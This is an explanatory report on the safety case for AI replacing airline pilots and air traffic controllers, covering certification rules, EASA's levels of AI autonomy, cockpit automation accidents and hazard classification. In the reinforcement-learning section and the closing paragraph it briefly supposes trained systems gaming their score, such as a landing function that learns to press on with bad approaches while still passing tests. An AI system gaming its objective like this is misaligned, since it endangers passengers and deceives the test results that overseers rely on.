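# AI in place of pilots and air traffic controllers: the safety risks and what would have to be proved

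## What pilots and controllers do, and how aviation approves machines

Airline flights depend on the pilots on board and on air traffic controllers on the ground, who direct aircraft so that they stay apart. Machines have done part of both jobs for decades. Companies and research programmes now want to give more of this work, and in some plans all of it, to artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that learns its behaviour through training. Before they can use such a system on an airliner or in a control centre, an aviation authority has to accept their evidence that it is safe. The two most influential authorities are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

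### The airline crew

An airliner normally has two pilots, a captain and a first officer. On each flight, one is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". They often swap roles between flights, but the captain keeps the final say. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring works the radio, reads the checklists, and watches the instruments and the pilot flying.

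That second role used to be called "pilot not flying". In *AC 120-71A* (2003), a circular on standard procedures for flight crews, the FAA wrote that the old term "misses the point", since studies of crew performance, accident data and pilots' own experience all indicated that the second pilot's role as a monitor is vital. The FAA replaced that circular in 2017 with *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers*.

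Much of this monitoring is cross-checking. For example, when a controller clears a flight to descend to 10,000 feet, three people check the number. The pilot monitoring repeats it over the radio, and the controller listens to confirm it is correct. The pilot flying dials it into the autopilot panel and says it aloud, and the pilot monitoring compares the panel with what they both heard.

The crew also decides how much fuel to take, whether to abandon a landing and whether to divert. Manufacturers write checklists for the failures they foresee, but the crew must also handle combinations nobody foresaw, such as two unrelated failures at once, or a sick passenger when the nearest airport has just closed. An applicant who wants to replace a pilot can take most of the routine duties from the manuals, but there is no list of the unforeseen ones.

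### The controller and the traffic manager

The FAA's *N JO 7110.634 ATC Service*, an amendment to the US controllers' handbook, gives the primary purpose of air traffic control as preventing collisions and keeping traffic safe, orderly and expeditious. Controllers do this mainly through separation, the minimum horizontal or vertical distance they must keep between aircraft. Flying's *Separation Standards*, a summary for pilots, gives the typical horizontal minimum with radar as three to five nautical miles. The usual vertical minimum for airliners is 1,000 feet. Two airliners flying head-on at cruising speed close a gap of five nautical miles in about 20 seconds, so the controller has to see the conflict minutes earlier.

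Controllers do more than keep aircraft apart. Near an airport, they put arrivals in sequence, with gaps that suit the runway and the turbulence behind each aircraft. Each controller is responsible for one block of airspace and has to agree with the controllers of neighbouring blocks on how each flight will cross the boundary. In an emergency, the controller moves other traffic out of the way, finds a runway and passes on whatever the crew asks for.

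The FAA's *Chapter 2. General Control*, from the same handbook, requires controllers to put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts first, and to use "good judgment" to rank everything else according to the situation. It also lets them depart from the prescribed procedures to help an aircraft that has declared an emergency. This kind of judgment is much harder to write into software than a fixed rule such as a five-mile separation minimum.

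The same handbook contains an argument for automation. Controllers offer some services only when they can. The limits the FAA lists include workload and the "pure physical inability to scan and detect" every situation, and a machine does not get tired of scanning.

Traffic managers, whom news reports often confuse with controllers, plan the flow of traffic hours ahead. If a thunderstorm is expected to halve an airport's arrival rate in the afternoon, a traffic manager holds departures at their gates or reroutes flights so that no controller receives more aircraft than one person can handle. A bad plan causes delays and may overload a controller, but the controller can still act to prevent a collision. A bad instruction from a controller can put two aircraft on the same path within a minute. A planning aid such as the FAA's SMART tool therefore needs weaker evidence than software that issues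 instructions to aircraft, and success at planning is poor evidence that software can control traffic.

### What machines already do

On a normal airline flight, the pilots often fly by hand for only a few minutes at each end. In between, the autopilot moves the controls to hold the heading, altitude or speed that the crew has selected. Another computer, the flight management system, stores the route, works out an economical climb and descent, and gives the autopilot a path to follow. The autopilot can also land the aircraft in fog if the runway has precise radio guidance and the aircraft and crew are approved for such landings. It follows the radio beams down, raises the nose when a radio altimeter measures a height of a few tens of feet, and on most airliners keeps the aircraft on the centreline after touchdown.

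Airliners also carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how many seconds remain before the closest approach and, if too few remain, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft exchange messages so that they do not instruct both crews to climb. On the ground, controllers have a conflict alert that projects radar tracks forward and warns of any two aircraft about to come too close. Engineers call such independent last-resort warnings safety nets.

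Nearly all of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote, so a reviewer can read a rule, ask why it is there and check that the code carries it out. The best-known partial exception is ACAS X, the newest generation of collision avoidance. Its predecessor, TCAS, used an algorithm that its designers built around scenarios. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the replacement as "weighted risk models developed through machine learning", which slightly overstates the role of learning. The designers of ACAS X wrote down a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move and had a computer work out the best advice for each situation, which is closer to optimisation than to learning from examples. The result is still a very large table of numbers that no engineer chose one by one.

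### How an aircraft design gains approval

An airliner can enter service only if its design has a type certificate, which is the aviation authority's formal finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. If the manufacturer later makes a significant change to the design, it must get that change approved too. The FAA applies this to all AI, so an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be certified again before any AI is added.

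The rules mostly set the required results and leave the choice of technology open. For aircraft systems, the designer has to show that the equipment performs its intended function and that its failures create no unacceptable hazard. The FAA used these rules when software first entered aircraft designs, and it expects them to be adequate for AI whose training has ended. Nobody has yet settled how an applicant would show that such AI complies. In the meantime, the authorities work case by case. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA was already applying its AI guidance to certification projects that year through special conditions, which are extra requirements that an authority writes for a design its existing rules did not foresee. The FAA uses issue papers for each project in much the same way.

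A conventional applicant starts with a system safety assessment. The manufacturer's engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or did the wrong thing. They call each effect a failure condition and classify it by severity, from minor to catastrophic. The more severe the condition, the less probable it must be. Two standards from the engineering society SAE International, ARP4754A and ARP4761, describe the method.

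Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a pump or a valve from tests and service history. Software does not wear out. It fails when particular inputs expose a design mistake that has been present since the first flight. The industry therefore relies on development assurance, which is planned, documented work that gives confidence that the developers have found their design errors. More work is required where an error would do more harm. The safety assessment gives every item a level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

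The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011. Its core is traceability. Aircraft requirements lead to system requirements and then to software requirements, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Testers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests did not reach. An unreached part means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. The developer must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

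Aviation's numerical safety limits apply to the failure conditions of a whole system. Engineers do not convert level A for the software inside it into a failure probability; the level reflects how much checking the developer did. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI in general, is therefore only half right when it cites the aviation method as proof that "verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds" are possible for highly complex systems. An applicant with a new kind of software cannot simply replace the checking with a good test score, because approval of conventional software never rested on a score.

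Air traffic systems come under separate rules. In the European Union, according to the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the air traffic control provider manages any change to its "functional system", which covers hardware, software, procedures and personnel together. The provider assesses the safety of the change, and the competent authority approves the complete change. Two regulations from 2023 add rules for the equipment and for the companies that design and make it. Separate regulations cover pilot licences and controller licences, and EASA lists both among the rules that its AI work may amend. In the United States, the FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, and its AI roadmap concentrates on aircraft.

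To replace a controller in Europe, an air traffic service provider would submit the changed control centre for approval, including its staff and procedures. To replace a pilot, a manufacturer would need a certified machine, and the authorities would then still have to change the operating and licensing rules that assume a person in the pilot's seat.

### Software that learns

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation instead of being written out by engineers. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and training sets the constants in them, called weights. Nobody can trace individual weights to requirements, which is one reason assurance for these components "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", as the FAA puts it on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning.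 EASA's proposed counterpart is learning assurance, which covers the data, the training and how well the trained component performs on new inputs.

In supervised learning, developers train a network on examples labeled with the right answers. To build a runway detector, they would collect camera images in which people have marked the runway. For each image, the network estimates where the runway is, a loss function measures how far the estimate is from the mark, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference.

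Reinforcement learning suits tasks where the right answers aren't known but outcomes can be scored. The program practises, nearly always in a simulator for work of this kind, and receives rewards or penalties for the results of its actions. A program for air traffic control might gain points when a flight arrives and lose many when two aircraft come too close. Training optimises the score, so the program may turn the same aircraft ten times if its designers forgot to penalise that. EASA dealt mainly with supervised learning in 2024 and left reinforcement learning for later.

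Whether a component keeps learning in service matters more for approval than how it was trained. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The developer of a fixed system can assess it as part of the design, and can retrain it on data from service as long as each new version goes through assurance again. A system that keeps changing has no single version to assess, and it may drift from the behaviour that was approved. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic that may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification. A system trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily belong to this class, because its developer can train it on millions of simulated flights and freeze its weights before the first real one.

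### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI applications by how much authority the machine has. The table combines the four levels from a conference presentation (EASA, 2026) with the finer divisions from the 2024 concept paper.

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it |
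| 1: augmentation and assistance | Supports the human's information gathering and analysis (1A) or choice of decision and action (1B) | Takes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Decides and acts on some tasks, with a predefined division of work (2A) or one that changes as the work goes on (2B) | Oversees, can override at any time, stays accountable |
| 3: advanced automation | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors remotely as a safeguard (3A) or takes no part (3B) |

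These levels describe a system's authority, while assurance levels A to E reflect the harm an error could do. A system that only advises may still do a lot of harm if its advice is wrong and the crew believes it. EASA's 2024 guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2, and said that for aircraft it would at first accept no learned component containing items at assurance level A or B. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) called that issue a "vector of exploration" when it opened the text for comment, so Level 3 is some way from being a route to approval.

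### Four things that "replacing the human" can mean

Much of the confusion about AI pilots and controllers comes from using one phrase for four proposals. In the mildest, called Level 1, the machine advises. It points out traffic the crew has not seen, or suggests a heading to a controller, and the person decides and acts, so no pilot or controller is replaced. The first approvals were likely to come at this level; Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun alerts and then traffic detection as the leading candidates.

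A machine that acts under supervision is a bigger step, although the number of people may stay the same. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system manages speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. At Level 2 the person can step in at any moment, but that does not ensure they will notice in time that they should. EASA itself warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

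Airliners could also fly with one pilot at the controls, either during cruise while the other rests (extended minimum crew operations, or eMCO) or for the whole flight (single-pilot operations, or SiPO). A European research call on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, seeks automation that takes over non-critical tasks so that the pilot can concentrate on essential ones. According to the call, this automation may play a significant role in the move to single-pilot flight. EASA's levels do not capture the reduction in crew because they describe how a system relates to its user, not how many users there are. A single-pilot cockpit could therefore have no system above Level 1. With one pilot at the controls, there is no colleague to hear the same clearance and check the same number.

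The FAA says AI "cannot be a copilot", though it can perform autopilot functions. The distinction concerns responsibility as well as wording. The FAA holds that when automation takes over a task that a person used to do, responsibility moves from that person to the system's designer, who has to state which duties remain with people and which have become requirements on the machine. Calling the machine a copilot also encourages the remaining pilot to expect it to fail as a person would, when it will fail in other ways.

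Level 3 removes every pilot and controller, though a person may still monitor the system from a distant room. If someone does, the applicant must also prove that the radio link and that person's attention are reliable. If nobody is monitoring, the designer must make the system perform every duty of the pilot or controller, including the duties that no manual lists.

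## What the record of cockpit automation shows

Each new generation of jets has automated more of the crew's work. Almost none of this automation was built with machine learning, but its record covers hundreds of millions of flights. That record shows how much automation can add to safety, and how automation and a crew can fail together.

### Accident rates by generation of aircraft

Accident rates are the best argument for automation. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology and gives ten-year average accident rates for each.

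| Generation | What it added | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 | about 1981 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 | about 2008 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management systems, terrain warning | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
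| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send commands to computers, which control the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Envelope protection means these computers block commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft.

Terrain warning has an even better record. Crews used to fly working aircraft into hillsides they had not seen, which is called controlled flight into terrain. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored terrain map and warns the crew to pull up. Over the last 20 years, the share of flights by aircraft with both this equipment and a flight management system rose from 68% to 99%, and the rate of fatal terrain accidents fell by 94%. Fourth-generation aircraft have had no fatal terrain accidents in the last decade.

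These figures can't show how much of the improvement is due to automation. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. The rates for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when airports, weather forecasts and air traffic control were also worse. PARC/CAST (2013), the report of a joint FAA and industry working group, attributes part of the improvement in terrain accidents to new approach procedures with vertical guidance. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate of the whole jet fleet fell by 60% between the last two decades, so many things were improving at once.

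The comparison also depends on how Airbus classifies aircraft and crashes. Airbus has an interest in the result, because it built the aircraft that made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so two crashes caused largely by automation count against the older group. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, in which 260 people died, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Boeing leaves it out for the same reason. I doubt that reversing either choice would close a threefold gap, but the gap is only a rough measure of what computers contribute.

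These figures are good evidence for giving crews better machines, but they all come from flights with a crew aboard, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to replace pilots.

### The 737 MAX: one sensor and an assumed reaction

Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air 610 crashed off Jakarta in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. On both flights, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

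The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall, and Boeing added MCAS to bring the handling back within the rules. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees to lower the nose. A pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control column. If the sensor still read high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

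On Lion Air 610, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Mechanics had fitted it shortly before the flight. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to lower the nose. The captain raised it again more than 20 times. He did not know what was lowering it, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He then gave control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

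A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. With a third pilot helping in the cockpit, they cut the electric power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta.

By the time of the second crash, the FAA had told airlines about this remedy, and the Ethiopian crew used it. But they had left the engines near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. It appears from the flight data that they then restored the electric power, after which MCAS activated again. Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report concentrated on MCAS, while the American and French agencies accepted MCAS's role but wanted more attention to how the crew had managed speed and thrust.

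Both crashes trace back to Boeing's safety assessment, which classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because Boeing assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. That classification allowed the design to depend on a single sensor. Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that its engineers had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault behind the movement. The test pilots felt the nose drop, but their control columns did not shake and their instruments did not show conflicting readings. The real crews had to find the cause among several alarms, most of which pointed to other problems.

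The assessment treated the pilot as a safeguard with a known response time, but nobody measured that time under the conditions that mattered. An applicant who writes "the human will intervene" in a safety case for AI makes the same kind of claim.

### Qantas 72: a false input that passed the filter

An obvious remedy is to use more sensors and compare their readings. On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people, was cruising off Western Australia. It had three air data units, all supplying angle of attack, and one of them began to send brief spikes of false data.

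Airbus had foreseen spikes, so the flight control computers compared the three values and, if one jumped, held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian investigators found that if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers could accept it as real. That happened, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that did not exist. More than 100 people were injured, many of them because they hit the ceiling.

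The crew saw contradictory stall and overspeed warnings, along with fault messages that kept coming back. They did not work out the cause during the flight. After a second, smaller dive, they flew by hand and landed at the nearest suitable airport.

The investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, so a design flaw can stay hidden through millions of hours of safe flying. But PARC/CAST describe a similar event in 2005, when software on a Malaysian 777 passed on data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, causing an upset near Perth. Envelope protection that overrides the pilot on a false input is a hazard, and its authority needs a limit.

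### Turkish Airlines 1951 and Asiana 214: the engines at idle

On two other flights, the engines stayed at idle during the approach and nobody noticed in time.

Turkish Airlines 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam at almost 2,000 feet on 25 February 2009 when its left-hand radio altimeter showed a height of minus 8 feet. The automatic throttle, which took its height from that altimeter, switched to its touchdown mode and closed the throttles. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and it held the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose as the speed fell.

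The crew had joined the glide path from above, and idle thrust is normal while descending to it, so at first the effect of the fault looked like what they wanted. The only direct sign of the change was a mode label on the display. The stall warning came at about 460 feet, the recovery was too slow, and nine of the 135 people on board died. The Dutch Safety Board found that airlines and Boeing had known of radio altimeter faults for years. The faults had looked harmless because pilots had coped with them on earlier flights.

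Asiana 214, a Boeing 777, had no equipment failures as it approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The airport's radio glide path was out of service, the weather was clear, and the aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that instead began a climb towards the altitude set in case the landing had to be abandoned. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle. Together, these actions put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it stopped controlling speed, but he believed it would still keep the aircraft at the selected 137 knots.

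The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB blamed the crew's management of the descent. It also listed as contributing factors the complexity of the automatic throttle and autopilot, and how Boeing's documents and the airline's training described them. The throttle had worked as specified, so it would have passed a test against its requirements, but those requirements did not cover what a reasonable pilot would expect it to do.

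### Air France 447: when the automation stops

Automation can disconnect when its inputs become unreliable. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France 447, an A330 crossing the Atlantic at night. The computers could no longer determine which speed was correct, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the aircraft lost its protection against stalling.

The right response was to hold the pitch and thrust roughly where they were and wait. Valid speeds returned within about a minute. But the pilot flying pulled the nose up, climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled the aircraft. The captain was on his rest break. Neither of the two first officers named the problem as unreliable airspeed or started the procedure for it, and they had not been trained to fly by hand at that altitude without reliable airspeed readings.

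The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle of attack readings too, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not make sense of what he saw. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

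The autopilot disconnected as designed. This was safe only if two people who had been monitoring a quiet cruise could take over at once, in the dark, with instruments that disagreed. An AI pilot that hands back control whenever conditions leave its approved range requires the same kind of takeover, and will tend to require it when the flying is hardest.

### How common these problems are

Individual accidents can't show how often miscommunication occurs between pilots and automation. To try to find out, the PARC/CAST group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 serious incidents from around the world, 734 confidential reports that US crews and controllers had filed between 2001 and 2007, and summaries of 9,155 ordinary flights that trained observers had watched from the cockpit. It also interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. It included only accidents with final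 reports available by July 2009, so its sample contains none of those described above.

Investigators identified manual flying errors in more than 60% of the 26 accidents. In over half, the pilots were "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. Pilots selected a wrong mode in 27% and were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter. These percentages overlap, and they are not rates for aviation as a whole, because the group chose accidents that involved control of the flight path.

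The observed flights are more informative about everyday work. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had first entered into the flight management system. Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of flights. The group defines a threat as anything that can add complexity and potentially reduce safety margins. Following the procedures for calling out and cross-checking modes did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided it had worked out beforehand what a mode would do next.

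Malfunctions were a factor in over half of the 20 serious incidents but in only 15% of the 26 accidents. The group interprets those incidents as cases in which pilots kept a malfunction from causing an accident. That's plausible, but the samples are small, and a malfunction may be one reason an event is formally investigated.

The report's first finding, that the aviation system "is designed to rely on" pilots to reduce risk, is the most awkward for an applicant. This reliance extends beyond emergencies. Authorities sometimes accept less precise or less thoroughly assured equipment because a pilot will check it. For instance, before take-off, a crew may use a map to confirm the position shown by the navigation system instead of using an automatic update. Some holding patterns in navigation databases are wrong, and pilots are expected to catch the errors. If the pilot is removed, the applicant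 has to re-examine every approval that implicitly depended on having one.

### The claim that most accidents are pilot error

It is roughly true that pilots cause most accidents, if "cause" means that investigators found a human error somewhere in the sequence. Supporters of automation often conclude that removing pilots would remove most accidents. That doesn't follow, because accident files cover the hazards that people failed to stop and mostly leave out the ones they stopped.

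*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, estimates that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. It starts from the same 20% of flights with a malfunction and from about 629,000 safe flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016. The figure follows if human error contributes to 80% of accidents, since 20% of 629,000 is about 126,000, and dividing that by 0.8 gives about 157,000.

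I think this number is much weaker evidence than it looks. It counts malfunctions that crews managed, and many of those would have hurt nobody if the crew had done nothing. A failed cabin fan and a failed engine count the same. The union also has an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit. The argument does establish that the usual statistics leave out the number of rescues, which could be large.

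Nobody has measured what fraction of malfunctions would kill someone without a correct response, but a made-up example shows why it matters. In a million flights, there would be about 200,000 malfunctions. If one in 10,000 of them would be fatal without a correct response, that makes 20 potential fatal accidents. A replacement that dealt with 95% of those would still leave one. That is more than ten times the actual 2025 rate from all causes, which was 0.09 per million flights on Airbus's count, even if the machine never made an error of its own. If the fraction were one in ten million instead, the same machine would look excellent.

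Later official work has not filled the gap. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, a study for the FAA, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) examined 20 confidential reports and five accidents, including Qantas 72 and both MAX crashes. They found that experienced crews made well-reasoned, well-timed decisions and that time pressure affected how crews responded. However, they did not try to quantify the responses, and they call their observations "somewhat speculative". In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) examined 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. These pilots knew when to depart from a checklist and worked out solutions to problems that had no checklist. The cases are good evidence of what people can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often people manage it, because they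 were chosen for their rescues.

Perez Gago's thesis (2025) comes closer. It used investigation reports from 2000 to 2024 to assess whether pilots responded appropriately to system failures. Crews of newer aircraft did so more often. Appropriate responses were particularly rare when instruments and navigation, fuel or autoflight systems failed, which fits the accidents above. But investigators seldom write reports on failures that crews handle easily, so this sample also over-represents cases that went badly.

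Rescues by automation go uncounted, as do rescues by pilots. Envelope protection may stop a stall without anyone filing a report, and a crew that turns away after a terrain warning lands normally. Boeing's list of accidents for 2025 includes two flights on which an airliner followed a collision avoidance instruction in cruise and someone on board was seriously hurt. If either manoeuvre prevented a collision, that is not recorded. The US Air Force is an exception because it counts the pilots saved by its automatic ground collision avoidance system. Pilots and automation also both contribute to many rescues. When US Airways 1549 lost both engines in 2009 and its captain landed it on the Hudson River, the Airbus's stall protection helped him, as the NTSB acknowledged.

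So the accident record cannot show whether machines or pilots are safer. To find out, someone would have to count every hazard that crews and machines meet, including those that caused no accident, and record who or what dealt with each one. According to a human factors specialist at MITRE, the organisation that runs the FAA's federal research centre, the industry has never had broad measures of what happens when safety issues arise on commercial flights. An applicant will have to collect this data, and until then the claim that "most accidents are pilot error" should not count as evidence in a safety case.

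### What the accidents require of a new system

| Accident | What went wrong | What an applicant would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | One false sensor drove a powerful function, and the assumed pilot reaction did not come | No single false input can produce a dangerous command; reaction times come from tests with every alarm the fault would set off |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | The crew used the published remedy but could not move the trim wheel at high speed | The recovery procedure works at every speed and workload at which the fault can occur |
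| Qantas 72 | Spikes in the data passed a filter designed to stop them | Bad inputs are tested in awkward sequences and timings, and protective functions have limited authority |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Two automatic systems used different heights, and the effect resembled normal flight | Connected systems detect conflicting data, and the crew gets a clear warning while there is still time |
| Asiana 214 | The throttle worked as designed but not as the pilot expected | Trained users can predict what the system will do in each mode, and low-speed protection works in all of them |
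| Air France 447 | The automation handed over a confusing aircraft without notice | The system stays safe until someone is ready to take over, or does not need anyone to |

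## Listing the hazards and setting the safety target

An applicant begins with the system safety assessment. Engineers do this before settling the design because the results determine how many sensors, computers and backups it needs. A mistake in the assessment affects all the later work, as Boeing's "major" hazard rating for MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

### From a function to its failure conditions

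A function that finds the runway with a camera and steers the aircraft down to it could stop with a warning, stop without one, or keep running and steer to the wrong place. Each is a separate failure condition. If the function stops with a warning at 3,000 feet in clear weather, the aircraft only has to make a second approach, while steering towards the grass at 100 feet may kill everyone on board.

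Analysts can easily combine cases that should be kept separate. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, reworked an earlier assessment of a system that warns a taxiing crew about areas it must not enter. The earlier assessment had treated a missing alert as the same thing as a failed alerting system. Pai separated the two because the neural network can miss a sign even when every part of the system is working. A self-test that finds a dead computer won't find this kind of error, because the network is still running normally.

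### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion figure

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on complying with the rule for aircraft systems, gives these classes for large aeroplanes. Air traffic services have their own targets.

| Severity | Typical effect | How rare it must be | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | May be "probable" | 10⁻³ |
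| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra workload, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour means once in a billion flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million hours, so the fleet has about a 9% chance of ever meeting a given catastrophic condition. This fits the FAA's verbal definition, under which nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole life of the type.

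The number comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all system failures together should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Since nobody could add up every hazard on an aircraft, they assumed there were at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

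The FAA still uses the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. It does not regard the figure as an accident-rate goal, and it will not accept a calculation alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Under a second rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. The engineers must assume that any one part will fail on any flight, even a part with an excellent record. The FAA also treats a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant can't show that they are independent. If two computers run the same faulty software, their failures may therefore count as one.

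### The credit for a crew's response

Many failures stay out of the worst class because a pilot can deal with them. The FAA lets an applicant take credit for this if three conditions are met. The system must produce the warning whenever the crew would need it, the crew must recognise it, and they must reasonably be expected to do what is required in time. The crew's action can't demand exceptional skill or strength or substitute for sound design. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to have applicants document pilot response times more clearly. In its 2024 circular, the FAA also asks what happens if the crew responds late or does nothing.

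Once the crew's response passes these checks, the analysis assumes the crew will carry it out. The analysis includes no crew error rate, because the FAA does not consider such figures feasible. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of the European rules and guidance for large aeroplanes, likewise acknowledges that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors.

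Suppose a fault makes an autopilot roll the aircraft slowly to one side in cruise. If the crew would notice and disconnect the autopilot, the engineers might class the fault as major and allow it once in 100,000 hours. With nobody aboard to do that, the roll continues until the aircraft is lost, which makes the same fault catastrophic. It then has to be 10,000 times rarer, and no single failure may cause it, so the same autopilot that was acceptable with a crew may need a second channel without one.

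An applicant who removes the crew has to repeat this exercise for every system on the aircraft, including those that contain no AI. Some of the definitions also need rewriting, because the hazardous class is defined partly by how overloaded the pilots are. Some designs rely on the crew's routine checks to catch hidden faults, and those checks need an automatic replacement. If one pilot remains, the applicant can still take some credit for crew actions but has to test them again with one person doing the work.

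A machine that takes over the pilot's response is also equipment, so it needs an assigned failure probability, which the pilot never had. Much of the disagreement about how safe an AI pilot must be comes from this difference.

### Hazards that a learned component adds

A learned component can fail in ordinary ways, such as when a chip breaks. It also has hazards that come from training, and it changes how interference and attacks can do harm.

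Developers can't collect examples of every situation the component will encounter. A runway detector trained mostly on images of dry runways may be used on one whose markings are hidden by fresh snow. The network will still produce an answer, because it computes an output for any image. Unless the designers add a separate check, nothing distinguishes that answer from a well-founded one.

A network can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Many networks attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer, but a score of 0.99 does not mean that the network is right 99% of the time. It might well give such a score to a taxiway, lit by a low sun, that it has mistaken for the runway beside it. Pilots make this mistake too. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway on which four airliners were waiting, and climbed away only just in time. But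 the crew had been uneasy enough about the lights ahead to ask the tower whether the runway was clear, and a high score from a network would give nobody a reason to ask.

Sometimes the component does what its developers trained it to do, but they trained it for the wrong goal. If they reward a landing function for completed landings and forget to reward it for abandoning a bad approach, it will learn to continue approaches that a crew would abandon. It will also score highly in tests that use the same scoring.

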